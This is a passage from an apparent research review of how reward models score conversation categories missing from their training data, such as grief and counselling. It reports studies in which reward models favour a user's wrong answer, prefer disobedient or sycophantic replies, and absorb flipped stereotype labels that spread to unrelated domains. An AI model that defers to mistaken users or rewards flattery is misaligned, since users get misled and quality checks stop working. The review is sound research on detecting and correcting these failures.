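In the main experiment, more data steadily improved the detection of planted errors and irrelevant replies, and the largest model also improved on maths, code and knowledge. But the loss soon levelled off or rose on three tests of subjective preference: Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and GPT-4's labels in RMB.

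Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model was losing its preference for long, heavily formatted replies while the raters kept theirs. To test this, they predicted the raters' choices from a combined score,

R = αD + βZ

where D is the difference between the reward model's scores for two replies and Z measures their difference in style. Z covers length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For length, a 300-token reply compared with a 100-token one has a difference of (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5, before rescaling. The researchers chose the weights α and β that best predicted the labels. If adding Z improves the prediction, the raters' choices depend on style in a way that the reward model's scores don't capture.

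For the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, controlling for style helped more at larger scales, as the researchers expected. It made almost no difference for HelpSteer2. Yet the loss there hadn't improved with more data either, so a mismatch over length and formatting can't fully explain the lack of improvement. Even with style controlled for, more training data didn't improve the subjective results, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. They controlled only for length and formatting, and note that they couldn't measure emotional and cultural preferences.

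They also compared the accuracy of ordinary reward models with and without the style terms. The next table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 without the forum votes.

| Test | Reward score alone | Reward score plus style |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| RMB helpfulness | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| OffsetBias (polished but wrong replies) | 63.8% | 78.9% |
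| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| RM-Bench chat (planted factual errors) | 51.9% | 78.3% |

On real users' votes, correcting for style adds only about a point. On tests where someone deliberately made the bad reply look good, it adds 15 to 26 points, which suggests that style was misleading the reward model. These larger gains probably overstate the problem, because the researchers seem to have fitted the weights to each test's own labels. The regression could therefore use any feature that happens to distinguish the bad replies in that test. For example, if planting an error usually makes a reply slightly longer, the regression would learn to favour the shorter one.

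Training on forum votes first made the model depend less on style. Without any correction, it scored 65.1% on RM-Bench chat, 13 points higher than the same model without that training. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when the preferred reply was longer and 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same when the preferred reply was longer and slowly rose when it was shorter. The model's choices became less correlated with length, but they were still more correlated with it than people's votes were.

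Later training can bring the preference back. The empathy reward model whose length bias spoiled the training of the Echo-N1 chatbot was fine-tuned from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. Its empathy pairs apparently outweighed what WorldPM had learned about length from 15 million votes.

### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and several now select their training data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this and other biases persist in four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant.

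The test for length bias gave each reward model a wrong solution to a school maths problem and a correct one of similar length. A language model then padded the correct solution from about 171 words to 477. The test for bias against hedging added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a question. In a test of agreement, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model had judged correctly without the suggestion.

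| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges (points) | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
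| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |

The older model scores longer answers so much higher that padding the correct solution raises its accuracy from chance to 83.7%. All four recent models have the opposite bias, and padding lowers their accuracy by 8 to 25 points. A correct maths solution padded to nearly three times its length may well be worse than the original, but it should still score higher than a wrong one, so the efforts to remove length bias seem to have gone too far.

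Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 is the most accurate model on PRMB's counselling replies, but its accuracy drops the most when replies are padded, and among recent models it most often prefers replies that agree with a mistaken user. So a good score on counselling doesn't rule out strong biases elsewhere.

The result for agreement comes directly from reward models' scores, and evidence of that kind is missing for personal advice. However, the test used questions with right answers, and a model that defers to a user about arithmetic may or may not defer to one about a family quarrel. The test also shows that a reward model shouldn't respond to every change in the prompt. It should change its ranking when the request changes, as RMGAP requires, but in this test the ranking changed because of the user's suggestion, which should have had no effect.

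Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length and hedging by removing a single direction from the models' internal representations, but this didn't work reliably for agreement.

### Sensitivity to one model's style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the prose of particular language models. They took 4,800 replies to ordinary chatbot prompts and measured how probable each reply was under each of ten language models. For model m, the measure is

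Δ = s_m − median of s for the other nine models

where s is the log-probability of the reply per byte of text. A high Δ means that the reply reads more like model m's writing than like the others'. The preference for text that is probable under a reward model's own pretraining is a related but separate matter.

Fein and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between Δ and the reward. Averaged over the ten language models, the absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Squaring these values gives a rough estimate of the share of variance explained, about 1%. For individual language models, they put the share at 4% to 16%. The strongest correlation, between the smallest Skywork model and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 0.37, or about 14% of the variance.

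All five reward models gave higher scores to text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, but not particularly to text resembling that of the models they were built from. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.06 with resemblance to the text of Qwen3-8B, its base, compared with 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. So familiarity with a base model's prose doesn't explain the pattern well. Replies in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have scored higher partly because they were better.

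A larger problem is that these correlations compare scores across 2,400 different prompts. The training objective leaves the level of scores for each prompt arbitrary, so a correlation could arise because some subjects get higher scores and also suit Qwen's prose. Fein and colleagues' results on length show how much this can matter. They had a small Llama model write 64 replies to each of 512 prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and reward was 0.32 when they pooled all the replies, but only 0.10 among replies to the same prompt. Only the correlation within a prompt affects which draft wins, and there length explains about 1% of the variance in reward, compared with about 10% in the pooled replies.

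### When tone is part of the answer

We can separate the answer to a maths problem from how it's written, but in a reply to someone whose father has just died, tone is part of the substance. "Your employer may offer bereavement leave" and "I'm so sorry about your dad. If you need time, your employer may offer bereavement leave" give the same practical information, but most people would consider the second better. A reward model that scored them equally would be wrong, even though it might pass a test for style bias.

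Reward models that penalise uncertainty about a factual answer might also penalise hedging that serves another purpose. A counsellor might say, "I could be wrong, but it sounds as though you went back to work too soon," to leave the client room to disagree.

So the relevant question is whether a reward model values a style more where the situation calls for it. Researchers could score a warm and a plain version of a reply to a grieving user, and do the same for someone resetting a router. The effect of the situation on the value of warmth would be

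[r(grief, warm) − r(grief, plain)] − [r(router, warm) − r(router, plain)]

Each bracket compares replies to one prompt, so the arbitrary constants cancel. A result near zero would mean the model applies the same preference for warmth everywhere, while a clearly positive one would mean it adjusts to the person's situation. The warm versions would need checking for changes other than warmth, for instance with *RATE*'s double rewrites.

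No existing experiment measures how much style affects scores in a category left out of training. The 1% figure for length comes from ordinary prompts and drafts by a single small model, and the tests of padding and hedging use questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to a model's style is worse in fields such as mental health, but they didn't test this. WorldPM's maths-only training comes closest to leaving a category out. It reduced performance only slightly, which shows that much of what a reward model learns about good replies is general, but not how much of that general learning is about substance rather than style.

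Style may count for more in a category missing from the training data, even if the reward model's preference for it is no stronger, because the model may be worse at detecting differences in content. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of any reply with headings. On a coding question, which it was trained to score, the better reply might lead by 1.0 on content and still win by 0.7 against a worse one with headings. On a message about grief, which its training data lacked, the better reply might lead by only 0.2 on content, so the worse reply would win by 0.1 because of its headings.

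## What does a reward model fall back on when training gave it no examples?

A reward model that was never trained on replies about grief scores them using properties its language model learned to represent in pretraining, such as a reply's tone and whether it answers the question. Preference training uses far less data and mostly determines which of those properties raise the score. If that data compared replies about code, the properties that helped to rank those replies also decide the ranking of replies about grief, whether or not they matter there.

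### How a coding pair changes the score of a condolence

A scalar reward model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one pair changes the score of an unrelated reply. If training adjusts only the weights in the sum, then

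change in score = η × (1 − P) × [h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)]

Here η is the size of the training step, P is the probability the model already gives to the chosen reply, and each h is a hidden state. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The new reply's score rises if its hidden state resembles the chosen reply's more than the rejected one's.

Suppose a reward model's hidden state has only three numbers, each with a clear meaning. (Real hidden states have thousands, and few of those numbers are so easy to interpret.) The model trains on one pair of coding replies and then scores two replies to someone whose father has died.

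| Feature | Coding, chosen | Coding, rejected | Difference | Grief reply A | Grief reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses what the user wrote | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gives detailed steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Acknowledges a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The bracket in the formula comes to 0.41 for reply A and 0.72 for reply B. Training on the coding pair therefore raises the score of reply B, which is full of steps, more than that of reply A, although A is probably the better reply. Some of what the model learned is useful, since both replies gain from addressing what the user wrote. But neither coding reply acknowledges a loss, so the pair can't change the weight on acknowledging a loss, which keeps its random value from before training.

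In practice, training usually changes the hidden states as well. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that starting with random weights can distort the pretrained features and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues trained the whole model in their experiments, and the results still matched what they had derived for fixed hidden states.

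There is also direct evidence that useful features exist before preference training. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of general language models were good at identifying which answers deserved a reward. Similar classifiers, built for a model that reasons in its hidden states, transferred well between subject areas.

### From Python to US history

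An older study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), tested transfer across a much wider range of prompts. The researchers trained reward models on one kind of prompt and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. Many of these changed the subject, difficulty, language or format, for example from cooking to maths. The researchers designed each of the rest to expose a particular mistake. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model from 2023, which they trained on only about 650 pairs at a time.

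Their main measure, elicitation, compares a reward model's accuracy with the best accuracy it could reach after training on the test category:

elicitation = accuracy after training on other prompts / accuracy attainable with data from the test category

The transfer gap is the difference between the same two accuracies, and elicitation is their ratio. Elicitation is meant to give the share of pairs the model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. It can make weak results look better than they are, though, because even a model that guesses has an elicitation of at least 50%.

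Training on Python problems gave 87% elicitation on questions about US history. The paper's introduction puts the accuracy at 84%, which implies that about 97% was attainable and that the transfer gap was about 13 points. The 90% accuracy given in an appendix is inconsistent with 87% elicitation, because the attainable accuracy would then exceed 100%. Elicitation was higher, at 96%, when the researchers trained on ordinary Python and tested on a version with altered syntax.

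Despite these results, the crafted tests suggest that the reward model had not learned to judge whether a reply follows the instruction. In one test, the prompt gives an instruction and mentions that the responder would receive $100 for disobeying it. After training on everyday instructions and exam questions, the model often preferred the disobedient reply. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

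The same happened to models trained on the narrow subjects that had seemed to transfer well. The table gives some of their results. The third column shows the accuracy of always picking the reply that is more predictable under the original language model, a rule that needs no preference training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Predictability rule | Trained reward model | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
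| Maths | Ignoring a reward for disobedience | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Python | Rejecting common misconceptions | 40.7% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer on request | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | One test of sycophancy | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The attainable accuracies show that the language model could tell the replies apart, so the failures come from what the training pairs taught it to reward. The last row shows that transfer can work well even on a crafted test. Pattern puzzles give no obvious reason to expect that training on them would help with sycophancy and hurt with trick questions.

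Two of the 69 combinations test something close to contested beliefs. In these, a reward model trained on Python or maths had to predict which of two comments got more upvotes on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The published figures imply that the model trained on maths was less than 60% accurate, but bad labels may explain this. When an undergraduate checked samples from seven of the datasets, they agreed with at least 95% of the labels in each of six, but only 61% (14 of 23) in ChangeMyView. With so few examples, 61% isn't clearly better than guessing. Upvotes also partly depend on when someone posts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model judges arguments.

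Other GENIES results support the idea that training selects among existing features. One method, Mass Mean Shift, works without retraining the language model. It averages the model's internal activations over good replies and over bad ones, then scores a new reply by how well its activations line up with the difference between the two averages. On the combinations that only changed the subject, difficulty or format, this did as well on average as ordinary training.

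The researchers also replaced six of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the test category. This completely changed the results for most of the combinations they tried, which would be surprising if the model had to learn a new skill from six examples. But a preference for short replies, learned from pairs in which the better reply was always shorter, persisted even when 10% of the pairs contradicted it.

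### Did the models simply prefer predictable text?

Clymer and colleagues noticed that their reward models' accuracy closely tracked that of the predictability rule, with a correlation of 0.7 across the 69 combinations. The rule picks the reply whose tokens have the higher average log probability given the prompt, so a reply that reads like ordinary internet text tends to win.

The trained model and the rule also agreed on individual cases, picking the same reply 70% of the time. The model's accuracy averaged 66%, so it matched the rule slightly more often than it picked the reply that followed the instruction. Some agreement is inevitable because both often pick the right reply, but two judges who are each right 66% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only 55% of pairs.

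A reward model has no built-in preference for predictable text. The weights in its final layer start out random, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels in training would produce a model that prefers the opposite replies.

The trained model's accuracy hardly follows the attainable accuracy, with a correlation below 0.07, and the attainable accuracy was close to 100% for most test categories anyway. This makes it less likely that the rule and the trained model do well on the same subjects just because the language model understands them.

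Or the model may have learned from its training pairs to prefer predictable replies, and then applied that preference everywhere. There are far more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so good replies are often more predictable. Choosing the more predictable reply picked the better one in 78% of training pairs for the ordinary combinations and 67% for the crafted ones.

The researchers tested this by checking whether models shared more of the rule's mistakes when the rule had worked better on their training pairs. For each model, they calculated what share of the test pairs that either the model or the rule got wrong were ones both got wrong. The correlation between this share and the rule's accuracy on the training pairs was only 0.2, which counts against the idea that the models had simply learned to prefer predictable text.

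The results were less clear when the researchers trained models on pairs in which the *less* predictable reply was usually better. If models learned a rule about predictability, they should have learned the reverse rule from these pairs and done worst where the original rule did best. Instead, the correlation between the two accuracies disappeared without turning negative. However, many of these training sets were narrow. In the sycophancy sets, for instance, the preferred replies often shared the same words, so a model could do well in training by detecting them.

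Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining text. Much web text sounds like a helpful, agreeable person, so the language model represents that manner strongly. When the better reply in a training pair also sounds helpful, the reward model could learn to score that manner rather than whether the reply follows the instruction. As a side effect, predictable replies would tend to score higher. The researchers consider their evidence for this weak.

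Larger models had the same problem. As models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy improved on the ordinary combinations but not on the crafted ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the predictability rule. Current models are much larger, and developers now train reward models on far more than 650 pairs. GENIES also doesn't test emotional support, so it is only indirectly relevant to distress.

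If the explanation is right, a reward model trained without any grief pairs should favour replies that resemble what people usually write to the bereaved. This would often work because the usual replies are kind, and it may partly explain why the general-only model in the counselling experiment still got 85.5% of pairs right. It would fail when the usual reply is wrong for the person, such as "he's in a better place" to someone who has just said she doesn't believe in an afterlife.

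### Values inherited from the base model

Language models also differ in the probabilities they assign to text, so reward models built on different language models could fall back on different preferences even when trained on the same pairs. Brian Christian, Jessica Thompson and colleagues measured such differences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They built on a method from the group's earlier *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), in which a reward model scores every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The earlier study found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

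To test this more widely, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" or "ability") and communion (relationships with others, as in "friends" or "family"). They put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

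For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just responding to how common the words were. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with an average of 3.7 to 2.3, compared with five to none for the Gemma-based models.

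The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. To compare Llama and Gemma directly, the researchers scored each possible reply by

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability of giving that reply and q is Llama's. The second part is positive when Llama is more likely to give the reply. The first part keeps the measure from being dominated by junk that neither model would ever write. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 entries when the researchers compared two small models, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

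To see whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with the same data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing. The Gemma-based model had moved towards agency words such as "choice" and away from words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model had moved towards "families" and "marriages".

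In training runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data shrank the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely close it. The source of the pairs made little difference. The 100,000 figure applies only to Llama and Gemma. A reward model based on Qwen, which leans even further towards communion than Gemma, was still clearly different from the Llama-based one after the largest run.

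The gap also remained in a Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those two models used the method from *Regularizing Hidden States*, which trains the model to keep generating text while it learns to score replies:

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term protects the pretrained features, which is meant to help on unfamiliar prompts. It may also protect the base model's values. Christian and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't compare models trained with and without the second term.

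One-word answers are very different from counselling replies. The earlier study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers were still short. Malik and colleagues used whole replies and found that reward models slightly preferred those from their own base model's family, even when the reward models were separated by training data. Training on the Tulu mix also increased the preference for Tulu's replies. Because the replies also differ in style, the result doesn't show that values carry over from the base model.

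### What this predicts for left-out categories

If preference pairs gradually overwrite what a reward model inherits from its base model, the inheritance should be strongest where the pairs are fewest. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. Two reward models with different base models and the same general training data should differ more in how they score conversations about grief than conversations about code. Adding grief pairs to both models' training data should bring their grief scores closer together.

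A user might write that his father died three weeks ago and that his manager keeps asking when he will be back to normal. One reply helps him decide what to tell the manager and how to regain some control over his week. Another asks who he has been able to talk to and suggests spending time with his family. A Llama-based reward model might favor the first reply and a Gemma-based one the second, even if both had learned to judge code in the same way. Neither reply is clearly better, so a benchmark with one right answer could miss this difference.

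Some existing results fit the prediction. The general-only model in the counselling experiment trained on 10,000 pairs, fewer than in the smallest run Christian and colleagues tried, so it probably kept much of what it inherited from Llama. Skywork's Llama-based reward model also did worse than its Qwen-based one on PRMB's therapy replies, although both trained on the same pairs. But PRMB's best model was also based on Llama, so the base model can't be the whole explanation.

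There is also reason to expect the effect to be small. The pairs that narrowed the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" came from general preference datasets, which presumably contain few questions about the greatest thing ever. If general pairs can change a model's scores on such a question, they can probably change its scores on grief too. How much of the inheritance remains would then depend on which features the general pairs involved and how many pairs there were.

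### When a chatbot is its own reward model

The reward models discussed so far in this section compute a score from the hidden state of the whole reply. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, most often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The trained chatbot then contains an implicit reward model, whose score for reply y to prompt x is

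r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the trained chatbot's probability of writing the reply, π_ref is its probability before training, and β is a constant. A reply scores highly if training made it more likely.

Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones. On familiar data, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

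Implicit and explicit reward models can share the same language model, data and loss. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference between them to implicit reward models depending more on the particular words in a reply. At each point in a reply, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely. If the chosen reply begins with "Yes", training raises the probability of "Yes" and can lower that of "Certainly", although the two mean the same. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of a good reply. An explicit reward model avoids this because its score depends on the hidden state, which is similar for replies with similar meanings.

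In a simplified case where every reply is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed, the researchers prove that an implicit model gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. An explicit model can still rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good replies from bad ones.

They then trained both kinds of model on prompts that ask whether the chatbot agrees with a statement. The four chosen replies all expressed agreement, and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked those replies with 100% accuracy. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, meaning they almost always scored disagreement higher than agreement.

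In a more realistic experiment, researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat from UltraFeedback or pairs of maths solutions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
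| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | General chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

New wording hurts implicit reward models, as the explanation predicts. But when the subject changes, they often do better than explicit ones, by about 10 points when the training data is general chat and the test is maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. These mixed results don't show that an implicit reward model would do worse than an explicit one on a category left out of training. Conversations about grief, for example, would bring both a new subject and new wording, and the experiment included no similar test.

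The researchers also ruled out other explanations. One was that an implicit model's task is harder because it must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but couldn't produce any. Changing which hidden states the explicit model used, or removing π_ref from the implicit model's score, didn't close the gap either.

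In the table, the explicit models trained on maths scored 48.7% on general chat, which is no better than guessing. In WorldPM, by contrast, training on maths-forum votes taught preferences that carried over well to general chat. The forum model had far more data, but the pairs also differed. Forum voters often choose between two correct answers, while the maths pairs used by Razin and colleagues set a correct solution against an incorrect one. If both solutions are equally clear, training on them barely changes the weight on clarity, just as the coding pair did not change the weight on acknowledging a loss. A developer without any grief pairs might therefore do better with coding pairs in which the chosen reply shows a closer reading of the user's problem than with pairs in which it only contains working code.

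## What reduces the loss on a category left out of training?

The most direct remedy is to put the category back into the training data, but a developer may have no labelled pairs for a category such as grief, or may distrust the ones available. Some other methods need only unlabelled conversations from the category, and several need nothing from it. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on a new language, dataset or style of reply, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the methods work on a missing kind of conversation.

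### Adding labelled pairs

In the counselling experiment, replacing half of the general pairs with 5,000 counselling pairs recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Nobody seems to have published results for 50 or 500 counselling pairs. The nearest evidence comes from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, in which Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a small reward model on ten labelled examples from CValues, a safety dataset. With three different sets of ten, the model got 82%, 86% and 85% of the test pairs right.

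This result may not carry over to subtler categories. A model trained on the full set of labels got 100%, so safe and unsafe replies in CValues must differ in some obvious way, which may not be true of two decent replies to a bereaved person. As in Clymer and colleagues' experiments, a handful of new pairs might also help a reward model use the right existing features but fail to overcome a strong bias, such as a preference for short replies.

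The source of the labels matters as well as their number. A developer who removed advice conversations because users reward flattery would gain little by restoring them with the same user ratings. Experts could label the pairs instead, or a language model could label them using written principles, as GPT-4o did for the counselling data. Neither source is a perfect standard, since the therapists who checked those labels sometimes disagreed.

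Biased labels can also do harm outside their own category. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) flipped a growing share of the labels in comparisons of job recommendations towards gender stereotypes. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, then used the models to pick replies for training chatbots. The more labels they flipped, the more often the chatbots recommended stereotypical jobs, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. Adding ratings known to be bad for a missing category could therefore be worse than leaving the category out.

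### Using conversations without labels

A company may have thousands of conversations about grief but no reliable judgements of the replies. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, learns from both unlabelled prompts and replies in a target category, such as grief, and labelled pairs from a source category, such as office tasks.

The language model passes its hidden state to two outputs. One is the usual reward score, trained on the labelled source pairs. The other, called the critic, is trained to give high numbers to source examples and low numbers to target examples. The difference between its average outputs for the two categories estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one category's hidden states would have to move to match the other's. Training then adjusts the language model to shrink that distance. If this works, a good reply about grief has a hidden state like that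 of a good reply about office work, and the two replies get similar reward scores.

Wu and Choudhury support the idea with a bound:

error on target ≤ error on source + (K / 2) × W

Here W is the distance between source and target, K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs, and the error is the average probability the model gives to the worse reply. DIAL is designed to reduce both terms on the right-hand side.

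They tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in four settings. Two used Reddit questions. One of these moved the reward model from English to Korean, Thai or Chinese, and the other moved it from tidied-up text to the original posts. The third, the ten-example setting, added 130,000 unlabelled examples from CValues. The fourth moved the model from short fragments of student arguments to whole essays, and there they measured the rank correlation between its scores and human marks.

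| Setting | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to another language | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Tidy to messy text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments to essays (correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

When the language changed, unlabelled text helped as much as labels in the new language. For essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap.

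None of the four settings introduces a new subject. The bound also assumes that one standard of quality applies to both categories, so it doesn't cover a criterion shift. In that case DIAL might even make the reward model worse, because it trains the language model to discard the information that distinguishes a message about grief from one about office work. A reward model needs that information if the two call for different replies, as helpfulness and harmlessness prompts did in Anthropic's experiments.

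DIAL also needs many real prompts and replies, so it would suit a developer who left out a category because the ratings were poor, but not one who deleted the conversations to protect users' privacy.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

A developer with no data from the category can try to preserve what the language model learned about consolation in pretraining. Wu and Choudhury tried the text-generation loss from *Regularizing Hidden States* for comparison. It helped on the essays but lowered average accuracy in the other three settings, by almost ten points with ten labelled examples.

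Le and colleagues propose a more direct method, representation anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the reward model for drifting away from it:

total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between hidden states

The difference is calculated only over the tokens of the two replies, usually in the last layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and the developer discards it after training. The weakest of the three penalty strengths tested worked best.

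The paper's 8-billion-parameter models learned from labels written by a much smaller model and were then tested on datasets they hadn't trained on. The paper reports that anchoring raised accuracy in 18 of the 24 combinations, lowered it in five and left one unchanged, for an average gain of about a point. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The clearest failure came from a Qwen model on the same two datasets, where anchoring lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and left the model less accurate than the small one that had labelled its training data. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer didn't help.

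The average gain may also have little to do with transfer. Anchoring cut the average shortfall against models trained on the test dataset from 6.37 points to 5.45. The unfamiliar dataset accounts for 5.22 points of the original shortfall, and the small model's poor labels account for the rest. So anchoring made up for most of the harm from the poor labels and left the transfer gap almost unchanged. It could still help a reward model whose labels are correct, but these figures don't show that.

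Anchoring isn't clearly better than simpler restraints. In a side comparison that included two unfamiliar datasets, penalising changes to the model's weights worked slightly better than anchoring on one and much worse on the other.

Earlier advice was to train a separate reward model instead of using the implicit one inside a chatbot trained with DPO. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found the separate model more accurate whether they changed only the prompts or only the replies. They then trained a small Gemma chatbot for two more rounds on new prompts, using one kind of reward model or the other to pick the preferred replies. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Razin and colleagues later found that implicit models often did better when the subject changed, so a separate reward model is a sensible precaution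 against unfamiliar wording but does not reliably reduce the loss on a missing subject.

### Rewards with readable weights

Another way to manage without examples is to write down what a good reply does. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty or gives feedback that is too harsh. A language model scores each reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers had the model they were about to train rank replies, using the constitution as a guide, and estimated the weights from those rankings.

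Each weight belongs to a named behaviour, so a developer can see whether the model rewards or penalises that behaviour. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. An ordinary reward model could reward sycophancy without anyone noticing.

The researchers then replaced the weight with a penalty and used the corrected reward to choose replies for further training. To test the chatbots, they had them rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. The stronger the penalty, the smaller the difference between the two ratings. The training texts were poems and maths solutions, but the penalty also reduced the difference for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader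 didn't always detect sycophancy.

Rubrics also limited the damage from the stereotyped job labels. The rubric checks whether a reply treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits, so training on the labels could do little to make the reward model prefer stereotypes.

A general-purpose rubric of 329 criteria probably includes several that apply to a crisis or a bereavement, such as avoiding harm, but those criteria may lack estimated weights. Gaebler and colleagues estimated weights for only 89 items, mainly those that varied among replies in their experiments, which concerned politics, harmful requests, feedback and recommendations. A criterion about pointing someone to a crisis line would get no estimated weight if no prompt called for one.

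A developer could set that weight by hand, which is easier than collecting thousands of pairs. DistressBench gives some reason to expect this to work, since language models could nearly always apply a clinician's criterion once they saw it. People who know the field would have to write specific criteria, because general ones about clarity and usefulness might well favour a practical reply to someone who isn't ready for advice. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training can exploit any behaviour the rubric omits.

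### Correcting known biases

If a reward model scores unfamiliar conversations partly by length or formatting, removing those preferences might help in every category. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this without retraining the model. They look for neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. When the model scores a reply, they set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity over a set of ordinary examples.

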